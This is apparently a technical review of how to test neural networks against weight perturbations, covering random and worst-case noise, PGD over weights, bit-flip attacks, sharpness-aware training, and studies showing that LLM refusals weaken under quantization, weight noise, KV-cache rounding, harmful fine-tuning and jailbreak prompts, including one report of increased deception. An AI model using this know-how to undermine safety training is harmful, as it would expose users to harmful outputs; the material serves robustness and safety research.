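Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, checked the effect directly on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. In this network, a batch normalization layer, which rescales values to a standard mean and spread, follows every convolutional layer. The size of the convolutional weights therefore has almost no effect on the output. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 1,990. It fell to 505 when they doubled those weights and rose to 7,936 when they halved them, close to the factors of four that the algebra predicts. Robust error, the share of test images that the network gets wrong with or without an attack, was 62.8% in all three versions. (Anyone repeating this check should also update the averages that batch normalization layers store for use after training, or the predictions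 will change.)

### A budget relative to each layer

The remedy is to limit the noise in each layer to a fixed fraction $\xi$ of that layer's own weight norm:

$$\lVert \nu^{(l)}\rVert_2 \;\le\; \xi\,\lVert w^{(l)}\rVert_2 \qquad \text{for every layer } l.$$

Doubling a layer's weights also doubles the permitted noise, so the noise has the same effect relative to the layer's output. To draw the noise, a tester can sample a standard normal number for each weight in the layer and rescale the resulting vector to norm $\xi\lVert w^{(l)}\rVert_2$. In the two-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 10% of each weight raises the average loss by 0.01 in both versions. With a per-layer budget, Stutz and colleagues measured an average rise in robust loss of 1.21 for their original network, 1.27 for the doubled copy and 1.36 for the halved one. They attribute the differences to the random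 draws.

Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, need their own rule. Stutz and colleagues treat each layer's biases as a separate layer with its own norm, and they leave batch normalization parameters unperturbed. Li and colleagues perturb neither the biases nor the batch normalization parameters. Either rule is fine for comparing networks if the tester applies it throughout. But under the first rule, biases that are all zero receive no noise, and under either rule the test doesn't measure the effect of errors in the normalization parameters.

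A per-layer budget doesn't cancel every rescaling, because a ReLU network can also be rescaled neuron by neuron, as *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) notes. Li and colleagues scale the noise to each filter, the group of weights that produces one neuron or channel. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues give each weight noise in proportion to its own size, with standard deviation $\rho|w_i|$. This cancels any rescaling by positive factors that leaves the function unchanged. One such rescaling occurs in transformers, where the query and key matrices are multiplied together, so one can grow while the other shrinks. But weights near zero get almost no noise, so a network with many such weights may look sturdier than it would on noisy hardware.

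The evidence on which version to use is mixed. Li and colleagues found that flatness tracked test error better with per-filter than with per-layer scaling. Stutz and colleagues found little difference in plots of robust loss. Per-filter scaling made networks look flatter mainly because it produced smaller changes, with an average norm of 21.49 instead of 33.13 for their baseline. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) reports that none of the scaling methods it tried prevented exploding values in some networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that identifying the layers of a new architecture can be cumbersome, though its conclusions were mostly the same without any scaling. A per-layer budget seems a reasonable default, and repeating the test with a per-weight budget is an easy way to check whether a ranking depends on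 the choice of budget.

Curvature measures need the same correction. When the noise is scaled to the size of each weight, the average rise in loss is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$ instead of $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. In the two-weight example, the sum is 2 in both versions. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler quantity for a single layer, the trace multiplied by the squared norm of the layer's weights.

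None of these budgets fixes the scale of the output. Multiplying the last layer by a positive constant keeps every predicted label but changes the probabilities. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up its scores pushes the cross-entropy loss towards zero, and the measured sharpness falls too. To correct for this, Andriushchenko and colleagues describe dividing the class scores for each input by their standard deviation across the classes before computing the loss. This makes networks with different training losses easier to compare, but it also removes real differences in confidence, so results are worth reporting both with and without it.

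Relative budgets are meant for comparing networks. A tester who knows the actual disturbance should set the noise size in that disturbance's units. If a chip adds noise of the same strength to every weight, the network with weights 10 and 0.1 is more fragile on that chip than the one with weights 1 and 1, and a relative budget would hide this.

### Running the test

The steps below follow Stutz and colleagues, with some additions. The same procedure can measure clean loss or task success if the tester leaves out the attack.

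1. Fix the budget, and use the same $\xi$ for every network. Stutz and colleagues used $\xi = 0.5$, so the noise in a layer could reach half the norm of its weights. At 0.25 the average rise in robust loss was never more than about 0.4, and ordinary fluctuations during training hid the changes they were looking for. Too large a budget can push the loss so high that comparisons mean little. It's safer to test several sizes than to guess one.

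2. Choose what to score. Clean loss suits questions about ordinary accuracy, robust loss suits questions about attacks, and task success suits systems that people judge by their final answers. These scores are poor substitutes for one another. Across the networks that Stutz and colleagues trained, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with flatness measured on robust loss, but only 0.27 with flatness measured on clean loss.

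3. Draw the noise independently each time, and say whether its norm is always at the limit or varies below it. If the norm varies uniformly between zero and the limit, its average square is only a third as large, and so is the average rise in loss wherever the quadratic approximation holds.

4. If the score is robust loss, attack the network again after every draw. Adversarial inputs computed for the original weights are unlikely to be the most harmful ones for the perturbed weights, so reusing them would underestimate the loss. Ten draws with 20 PGD steps each take 200 gradient computations per batch of images, compared with ten forward passes for clean loss.

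5. Subtract the score of the unperturbed network. Otherwise a network whose loss is high to begin with will look sharp. The attack should be equally strong on both sides, because a stronger attack on the unperturbed network makes the difference too small.

6. Report the spread across draws as well as the average.

For robust loss, the result is the average over test examples of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta; w+\nu), y)\Big] \;-\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta; w), y).$$

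Stutz and colleagues used ten draws per batch and found standard deviations of 0.3 or less for almost all their networks. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of ten independent draws has a standard error of about 0.1. The gap between 1.21 and 1.36 for two equivalent networks is therefore unsurprising, and a similar gap between two different networks would be weak evidence that one is flatter.

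They also drew new noise for each batch of 128 images. That is fine for estimating an average, but it mixes differences between directions with differences between images. Anyone who wants to know what share of directions is harmful should run each draw on the whole test set.

### How many draws a claim needs

Before testing whether most directions are harmless, we need to define harm, for example as a fall in accuracy of more than one percentage point. Suppose that at least 10% of directions are harmful. Then the chance that $n$ independent draws are all harmless is at most $0.9^n$, which falls below 1% once $n$ reaches 44. So if 44 draws are all harmless, we can claim with 99% confidence that at least 90% of directions are harmless. In general, to support a claimed share $p$ with a permitted error rate $\gamma$, we need at least $\ln\gamma/\ln p$ draws, all of them harmless.

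| Share of directions claimed to be harmless | Draws needed with no failures, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 44 |
| 95% | 90 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |

If some draws fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an exact bound from the binomial distribution. The 90% claim then needs 64 draws with one failure or 81 with two. The tester has to fix the number of draws before starting, because adding draws after each failure until the claim passes lowers the true confidence below 99%. Chen and colleagues applied the two-sided version of the method to language models. This version splits the 1% chance of error between an upper and a lower bound, so the 90% claim would need 51 draws without a failure instead of 44. They used 100,000 draws, enough to estimate a share near 90% to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

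A random test supports a claim only about noise of the size and distribution that the tester used. No number of draws can rule out one bad direction, because nearly all draws are almost perpendicular to it. With a million weights, a cosine of 0.01 with the worst direction is ten standard deviations from the mean and occurs about once in $10^{23}$ draws. Even that draw would show only one ten-thousandth of the damage that curvature causes along the worst direction at the same norm.

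### Signs of a bad test

Unequal norms across models are the easiest fault to check for. A tester can compute the ratio $\lVert\nu^{(l)}\rVert/\lVert w^{(l)}\rVert$ for each layer of each model and see whether the ratios match. Chen and colleagues used equal norms for the random and worst-case changes to the same model, so those two results are comparable. But they set the noise as a fixed standard deviation per weight, so its norm may be a different fraction of the weight norm in another model.

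Another warning sign is disagreement between likelihood and task scores, so a test that reports only one of them can easily mislead. Chen and colleagues saw task scores collapse suddenly, but when they scored one of the same models by the likelihood of the right answer, the score changed smoothly with the noise. Both results can be accurate, because a model's confidence in an answer can fall while the answer stays the same. Stutz and colleagues found the opposite problem in image classifiers. When robust loss was above about 2.3, the loss of random guessing among ten classes, reducing it had little effect on robust error.

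A single plotted direction, or a surface plot along two random ones, is also weak evidence, because such plots mostly show average curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, built an artificial loss that curved downwards in hundreds of directions and upwards in somewhat more. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random two-dimensional slices showed both kinds of curvature. They also studied two image networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose Hessian eigenvalues ranged from −16.4 to 5,007.9 and from −109.1 to 1,937.5. Both networks had negative curvature, but both seemed to sit at a minimum when plotted along random directions. Moving the second network's weights along its direction of negative curvature cut the training loss by more than a factor of ten.

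Plotting one direction is acceptable as an illustration if a larger sample backs it up, as in the work of Chen and colleagues. But even averaged over several random directions, the loss can look flat when it rises steeply in the worst direction. Stutz and colleagues plotted a network trained with harmful weight changes, and it looked flat along random directions but particularly sharp along directions chosen to raise the loss.

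## Searching for the most damaging weight change

Random weight changes almost never point close to the most harmful direction, so a tester has to search for it. The usual method is to apply PGD to the weights instead of the input. As with inputs, the damage found is a lower bound on the worst damage possible within the perturbation budget.

### PGD over weights

Stutz and colleagues search over weights and inputs together. They limit each layer's change to a fraction $\xi$ of its weight norm, as in their random test, and work on one batch of 128 images at a time.

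1. Start from a random weight change $\nu$ inside the budget and a random input change $\delta_b$ for each image $b$. Starting from $\nu = 0$ is risky because the gradient at the trained weights is small and carries little information about curvature.

2. Ascend. Compute the batch's total loss at the perturbed weights and inputs, and its gradient with respect to both. One backward pass through the network gives both gradients. If $g^{(l)}$ is the gradient for layer $l$, the weight step is
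$$\nu^{(l)} \leftarrow \nu^{(l)} + \alpha\,\lVert w^{(l)}\rVert_2\,\frac{g^{(l)}}{\lVert g^{(l)}\rVert_2}.$$
The images move as in ordinary PGD.

3. Project. If a layer's change is now longer than $\xi\lVert w^{(l)}\rVert_2$, shrink it to that length. Do the same for any $\delta_b$ that has left its own budget.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Stutz and colleagues used 20 iterations.

5. Restart from new random changes and keep the run with the highest loss. They used ten restarts.

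6. Subtract the robust loss of the unperturbed network.

Moving the weights and inputs together takes 200 gradient computations per batch, compared with about 4,000 for a full 20-step attack on the inputs after every weight step. But the inputs may lag behind the last few weight steps, so it is worth running a fresh input attack on the final weights.

The budget for a worst-case weight change has to be far smaller than the budget for a random one. Stutz and colleagues used $\xi = 0.00075$ for the search and $\xi = 0.5$ for random noise. Although the search's budget was about 667 times smaller, the change it found raised the robust loss of their adversarially trained baseline by 6.48, more than five times the increase of 1.21 from random noise.

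### Which images the search uses

The worst-case weight test defined earlier has one change $\nu$ for the whole dataset. Stutz and colleagues instead find a new $\nu$ for each batch, score it on the same batch, and average the results over the first 1,000 test images. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, go further and consider the worst change for each individual example. If $L_i(\nu)$ is the loss on example $i$, and the batches are of equal size, the exact maxima are ordered as follows:

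$$\max_\nu \frac1n\sum_i L_i(\nu) \;\le\; \operatorname*{average}_{\text{batches } B}\Big[\max_\nu \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B} L_i(\nu)\Big] \;\le\; \frac1n\sum_i \max_\nu L_i(\nu).$$

The batch size used in the search can change the result substantially. Suppose that one weight change raises the loss on one image by 1 and lowers it on another by 1, and that the opposite change does the reverse. The worst-case rise is 1 for each image alone, but neither change affects the average loss over both. Results from searches with different batch sizes are therefore not comparable, even at the same $\xi$.

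To estimate what an attacker could do to a deployed model, a tester should find the weight change using one set of images and score it on another. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) used 128 images for the search on CIFAR-10 and 256 on ImageNet, then scored the result on the whole test set. That set included the search images, but they were too small a share to matter much. The search used the undamaged network's outputs as targets, so it didn't need true labels. When Rakin and colleagues varied the ImageNet sample from 16 to 256 images, 128 worked best and 16 worst, although the differences were small.

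### Training against harmful weight changes

Two training methods from 2020 use a shortened version of this search. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added it to adversarial training. Their objective is

$$\min_w\,\max_\nu\; \frac1n\sum_i\, \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon} L(f(x_i+\delta_i;\, w+\nu), y_i),$$

with a per-layer limit on $\nu$, typically 0.5% of the layer's weight norm. For each batch, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) takes ten PGD steps on the images and one gradient step on the weights. It then computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones. Adversarial training already needs about eleven gradient computations per batch, so one more adds little. Wu and colleagues report an overhead of about 8%.

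Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) was introduced to reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in training while it keeps rising on training images. On CIFAR-10, AWP raised robust accuracy at the end of training from 44.44% to 54.73%. The gain was smaller, from 52.60% to 54.04%, for a larger network scored at its best point in training against a stronger set of attacks. Random weight noise hardly improved robust accuracy at up to 30% of the weight norm, and at 60% and above it made the network hard to train.

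AWP flattens the loss in the worst direction, but other methods do too. In the tests by Stutz and colleagues, AWP cut the worst-case rise in robust loss from 6.48 to 2.68. AutoAugment, which trains on altered copies of the images without searching over weights, cut it to 0.69. AWP remains a standard remedy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), for example, lists flatness regularization, citing AWP, alongside data augmentation.

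SAM, the other method, uses clean images. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set out to minimise $\max_{\lVert\nu\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\nu)$, where $L(w)$ is the average training loss. They approximate the maximum with a single step along the gradient:

$$\hat\nu = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w+\hat\nu),$$

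where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, so Foret and colleagues let the ordinary training runs last twice as long. SAM still cut the ImageNet error of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, from 20.3% to 18.4%. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 1.0 with SAM and 24 without it. They also varied the number of examples that share one $\hat\nu$, and found that smaller groups tended to give better test accuracy.

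In *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Chen and Zhou (2026) point out that SAM does not necessarily reduce the maximum loss near the current weights, because it computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. They argue that SAM works because the gradient at the shifted weights indicates the worst nearby direction more accurately than the gradient at the original weights. That gradient is often still inaccurate, and taking more ascent steps can make the update worse. Their alternative, XSAM, measures the loss in several directions within a two-dimensional plane and moves away from the highest value. Because XSAM repeats these measurements only occasionally, 200 passes over CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 took 2.43 hours, compared with 2.40 for SAM.

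Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that SAM often gave language models a worse validation loss than ordinary training, even with twice the computation. The curvature of cross-entropy shrinks as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, whether or not the prediction is right. SAM could therefore reduce sharpness by making the model overconfident, without making its outputs less sensitive to the weights. Their Functional-SAM mostly prevents this. It uses the shifted weights to compute how the outputs depend on the weights, but the original weights to compute how the loss depends on the outputs. Combined with a rescaling of the weight change, it outperformed ordinary training in models of up to about a billion parameters.

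Plain SAM can still be useful for making a model that survives later changes to its weights. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) took OLMo-2-1B, an open language model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more with SAM. Compared with the standard recipe, the model lost 31% less of its earlier ability after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 40% less after rounding to 4 bits. In their smaller models, SAM gave a similar or worse loss before any such change, so these results are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues. Watts and colleagues expected SAM to reduce mainly the average curvature because they used small batches, so its benefit is not clear evidence of better worst-case flatness.

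Other recent work tries to make SAM faster or extend it to new settings. *Temperon* (2026) aims to match SAM's quality in a third less time. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) combines SAM with a newer family of optimizers. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts SAM to training language models on human preferences.

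### Counting changes in stored bits

An attacker who can flip bits in memory is limited by the number of flips rather than by how far the weights move. Rakin and colleagues studied this attack on networks with 8-bit integer weights. In each round, their search uses gradients to choose the most promising bit in every layer, tries each of these flips separately, and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

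In a ResNet-18 with about 93 million stored bits, flipping 13 chosen bits (the median over five trials) cut ImageNet accuracy to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Accuracy had been 69.8% before rounding to 8 bits and 69.5% after. Flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point. ResNet-50, which has more than twice as many bits, needed only 11 chosen flips.

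The random result depends heavily on the number format. An 8-bit integer stores a weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127, with the step size chosen so that the largest weight in the layer is 127 steps. Flipping even the most significant bit changes a weight by only 128 steps, roughly the size of that largest weight. A floating-point number includes an exponent, and flipping the exponent's top bit multiplies a typical small weight by an enormous factor. The table shows the effect on a weight of 0.01.

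| Format | Value after flipping the top bit (the exponent's, for floating point) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, largest weight in the layer 0.5 | −0.49 |
| 16-bit floating point (half precision) | about 655 |
| 32-bit floating point | about $3.4\times10^{36}$ |

A single weight of $10^{36}$ outweighs all the others in its layer and passes huge values to later layers. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen 32-bit weight was enough to make ResNet-18 malfunction. Only one bit in 32 is the top exponent bit, but 100 random flips would hit at least one with a probability of about 96%. The test that lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by less than a percentage point would therefore probably make the unrounded network malfunction. Bit-flip tests should use the format in which the deployed model stores its weights, and reports should name the format used.

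### The smallest change in closed form

A formula can replace the search in one special case. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, which appeared in January 2026, derive the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output. Suppose the layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a matrix $W$, and the product has to shift by $d$ for the network to give that output. The change $\Delta W$ must then satisfy $\Delta W z = d$. Any part of $\Delta W$ that acts only on directions perpendicular to $z$ adds to its size without helping, so the smallest solution is

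$$\Delta W = \frac{d\,z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert_2^2}, \qquad \lVert\Delta W\rVert_2 = \frac{\lVert d\rVert_2}{\lVert z\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$ treats the matrix as one long list of weights. For the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, this gives the same 0.02 as before. For several inputs at once, $z$ and $d$ become matrices with one column per input, and $\Delta W$ is $d$ times the pseudoinverse of $z$.

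Finding $d$ is the hard part for any layer except the last, because it means running the later layers backwards from the chosen output. Evans and Tanner assume that these layers are invertible near the input. ReLU and pooling discard information, so with them the method generally gives only an upper bound on the smallest weight change. The last layer requires no inversion. If the top score leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$, the smallest change to the scores that ties them lowers the top score by $\gamma/2$ and raises the runner-up by $\gamma/2$. The smallest weight change that does this has norm $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,\lVert z\rVert_2)$.

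They compared the formula with a gradient search on a five-layer network whose activation functions are invertible. The search was set up to change one label, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the weight change. With $\lambda = 1$ it succeeded in every layer, but the weight changes were 1.3 to 3.9 times as large as the minimum. With $\lambda = 100$ it came within 7% of the minimum in the last two layers and failed in the first three. With $\lambda = 200$ it failed in every layer, so a tester who tried only that setting might have concluded that no small harmful change existed.

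The formula gives the smallest weight change that produces one chosen set of output scores. If the change is made in an earlier layer, other scores with the same wrong label might need a smaller change. Spreading the change over several layers can also make it smaller, but Evans and Tanner have only a looser lower bound for that case, not a closed form. For large models, they replace the inverse with a local linear approximation, which estimates sensitivity without a guarantee.

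The most vulnerable layer may depend on how the tester measures size. In the five-layer network, the first layer needed a change about four times as large as the last. But when Rakin and colleagues attacked single layers of VGG16, another image network, 20 flips in the first layer reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10.06%, while 20 in the last left it at 84.61%. The networks also differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the size measure, but they are a good reason to search every layer.

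### How a search fails

PGD can miss most of the possible damage if it takes too few steps. Suppose a loss has two weights, a gradient of (1, 0.1), and curvatures of 1 and 100 along the two axes. The gradient points almost entirely along the first axis, but when the weight change is limited to length 0.1, most of the possible damage is along the second. PGD from the original weights with steps of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.11 after one step, 0.37 after three and 0.51 after six, close to the maximum of about 0.515. Moving from the original weights along the gradient found after the first step, as the argument by Chen and Zhou suggests, raises the loss by 0.33, a considerable improvement over a single PGD step for one extra gradient computation.

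Plotting the highest loss against the number of steps, and doubling that number until the curve levels off, shows whether the search has taken enough steps. Wu and colleagues found that one weight step worked as well as five or ten, but they measured the trained network's robustness, not how close the search came to the maximum. The step size also needs checking. Stutz and colleagues used steps of 0.001 times the layer's weight norm with a budget of 0.00075, so each step was longer than the radius of the ball. Repeating a few runs with shorter steps would show whether the search was skipping points with higher loss.

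Masked gradients are harder to notice because the loss curve also levels off. A very confident network can have gradients so small that rounding errors dominate them, and rescaling the step, as Stutz and colleagues do, also rescales the errors. In that case it helps to maximise the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the correct-class score instead of the cross-entropy. Rounded weights cause a similar problem because the gradient of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Rakin and colleagues avoided this by taking gradients directly with respect to the rounded weights, and measured the real loss after every trial flip.

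Two quick tests can expose masking, whatever its cause. First, random changes of the same norm should almost never do more damage than the search does. Second, the search should succeed when the budget is very large. At $\xi = 1$ the budget allows the search to set every layer to zero, so accuracy well above chance means the search is broken.

A single run can also be unlucky. Rakin and colleagues repeated their attack on an 8-bit ResNet-32 five times with different search images, and it needed 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips to bring CIFAR-10 accuracy below 11%. Someone who had run only the 31-flip trial would have overestimated the number of flips required almost fourfold. The remedy is to report the worst result from several restarts along with their spread, and to add restarts if the worst result keeps getting worse. Two of the restarts can begin along the top Hessian eigenvector, one in each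 direction. But restarts don't remove the variation between training runs. When Stutz and colleagues retrained their baseline, its worst-case result fell from 6.49 to 5.1, so a difference of that size between two training methods is weak evidence that one is better unless several networks are trained with each.

A tester can use the closed form for the last layer to check the search. The tester searches only that layer, with one image, for the smallest weight change that alters the label. The result should equal or slightly exceed $\gamma/(\sqrt2\,\lVert z\rVert_2)$. A much larger value suggests a weak search, and a smaller one suggests a bug.

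## Results of both tests on large language models

A language model with 7 billion weights can be changed in far more directions than an image network, so a random change should be even less likely to line up with a harmful one. Chen and colleagues ran both tests on language models and found a very wide gap between the results. They scored each model on four benchmarks of general ability, mathematics, coding and safety. The safety benchmark, AdvBench, is a list of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They moved the weights equal distances in random directions and in the most harmful direction they could find, and scored the model at each step.

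### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

As random noise increased, the scores stayed almost level up to a threshold and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the level region a basin. In their account, pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and later fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. Increasing noise should therefore destroy refusals before fluent English. The conference version, *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, adds that the basins grow with model size.

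They tested the claim statistically on AdvBench with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. With 99% confidence, more than 90% of random directions were harmless at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.01$ per weight. This is good evidence that most directions are safe, but nearly one in ten could still be harmful.

The basin's width is less certain than its existence. Chen and colleagues give its size as $\sigma = 0.003$ in one place and 0.03 in another. Their raw scores show coding ability at zero by $\sigma = 0.006$, but they report that refusals were intact at a higher $\sigma$. Both results could be right if refusals withstand larger perturbations than coding ability does. But a model that can no longer write working code may also be unable to write a harmful answer, and a safety score can count this inability as success.

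Every score collapsed at the smallest step tested along the worst direction, so the collapse begins at some smaller step that the experiment didn't identify.

Fine-tuning better shows how small a harmful change can be. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary data, the scores behaved much as they did along a random direction. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly destroyed refusals while the other scores held steady. The harmful direction is thus close to the worst one for refusals but not for general ability, so a test of general ability alone would miss the damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a safer way to fine-tune, also found that very little harmful training signal could destabilise refusals.

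Chen and colleagues put the radius of the flat region at about 251, while fine-tuning on AdvBench moved the weights by only 0.071, about 3,500 times less. These distances are consistent because a random change of norm 251 moves the weights by only about $251/\sqrt{7\times10^9} = 0.003$ along any one direction chosen in advance. Fine-tuning moved them about 24 times as far along its own direction.

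Treating ordinary fine-tuning as a random direction is riskier than these results suggest. Liu, Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even benign fine-tuning weakened safety training, so a developer can't assume that a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests just because the training data looked harmless. Chen and colleagues also use the basin's size to bound the damage from any fine-tuning, but that result is separate from these measurements.

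### Why pass-or-fail scores stay level

The flat region appears when the score counts right answers, but not when it measures the likelihood of the right answer. To see why, suppose a model writes an answer of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and always picks the token with the highest score. At every step, the right token scores 5 higher than the only alternative. Weight noise changes each of these gaps by an independent random amount, whose standard deviation $s$ grows with the noise.

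| Spread of the shift, $s$ | Average cross-entropy per token | Chance that at least one token changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.038 | 46% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 99% |

The cross-entropy starts to rise immediately and is over 60% higher at $s = 1$, where the model still almost certainly writes the same answer. By $s = 3$, the answer is almost certainly different. In a real model, the leads vary and one changed token need not spoil an answer, but the same mechanism can make performance hold steady and then drop sharply while the scores change smoothly.

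The plateau depends on how far a refusal leads a compliant reply. If the lead is only 1 instead of 5, noise with $s = 1$ reverses the choice 16% of the time. A benchmark of blatantly harmful requests can therefore show a wide basin while refusals of borderline requests are already changing.

### Rounding and noise applied to safety training

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, found that safety training can fail under changes not designed to be harmful. They tested two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, under quantization (rounding to fewer bits), Gaussian noise on the weights, and Gaussian noise on the activations (the intermediate values computed for a given input). The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard set. The researchers used three automatic judges to estimate how often the models complied: HarmBench's own classifier, the safety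 model Llama Guard 3, and a simple search for refusal phrases.

Liu and colleagues also measured ordinary ability by accuracy on 11 tasks and by perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, and lower is better. The table gives results for the Llama model.

| Change | Perplexity | Task accuracy | Harmful, HarmBench classifier | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
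|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.03 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 13.86 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, $\sigma = 1$ | 10.43 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, $\sigma = 2$ | 20.75 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 10% of the activations' spread | 15.90 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

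Rounding the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers, although it raised perplexity less than any of the noise in the table. Weight noise at $\sigma = 1$ raised perplexity more but increased the HarmBench rate by only 4 points, which could be chance with about 300 prompts. The weight-noise results are weaker evidence of fragile safety training than the rounding results, because noise clearly increased harmful answers only when it also seriously damaged the rest of the model.

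The noise levels can't be compared directly with those of Chen and colleagues. *Aligned but Fragile* describes $\sigma$ as the absolute scale of the noise. But noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every weight would wreck a model whose weights are mostly far below 1, so the unit must be smaller.

In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, by contrast, rounding the weights to 4 bits changed the HarmBench rate from 29.7% to 27.7%, so there was no sign that this made the model less safe. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well broke the model, giving it a perplexity of 3,232. HarmBench's classifier then classified 0% of its answers as harmful, Llama Guard 72%, and the search for refusal phrases 100%. Safety scores for a broken model mean almost nothing, so a tester should read some of the answers.

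Liu and colleagues then gave the Llama model 100 steps of further safety training, which lowered the HarmBench rate to 6.7% for the unperturbed model and 9.0% after rounding its weights to 4 bits. They trained it for ten more steps, estimating the direction of improvement from the loss at randomly perturbed weights, and the rate after rounding also fell to 6.7%. That is a difference of only about seven prompts, and the ten extra steps made no difference under weight noise at $\sigma = 2$.

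### Rounding error compared with noise of the same size

Rounding to 4 bits changes the weights in one specific way, so its effect could come from the size of the change or its pattern. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated the two in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. One test measured how often a model continued a reply that already began with compliant words. Another used jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around refusals, and let the model begin its own reply.

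After rounding, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, according to an automatic judge. Based on human labels, the increase was larger, at 19.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4. But Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fewer of the jailbreak prompts after rounding, 34.8% compared with 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

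Kaya then replaced the real rounding error with shuffled copies of it and with Gaussian noise of the same size. Individual draws moved the rates by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the error changed the shift almost proportionally. Half the real error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often but barely changed the likelihood it assigned to ordinary text.

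A near-proportional response is consistent with a first-order effect. Averaging over random draws cancels such an effect, so noise could move refusals by several points in each draw without changing the average. Reporting the spread across draws as well as the average would reveal the effect.

The number of bits doesn't predict the effect either. The Q4_K_M format, from the widely used llama.cpp software, didn't shift either of the two affected models, although another format with the same bits per weight did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also cites an audit by Kadadekar (2026) in which refusal rates changed by up to 57 points for some quantized models, but by no more than 3 for any Q4_K_M model.

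Measures of general ability do not reliably reveal when a model has become less safe. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding increased deception and compliance with harmful requests while scores on one instruction-following test stayed high. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes similar earlier findings, in which the effects of safety training weakened while perplexity remained low.

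### Changes to activations

Rounding can also affect the key-value cache, where a model stores values about the text it has already read. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured refusals on 320 HarmBench prompts as the number of bits per cached value fell. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% at full precision, 73.1% at 4 bits, 71.6% at 3 bits and only 13.4% at 2 bits, much like the plateau and collapse that Chen and colleagues saw under weight noise. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell earlier, from 51.9% at full precision to 49.7% at 4 bits, 32.8% at 3 bits and 16.6% at 2 bits.

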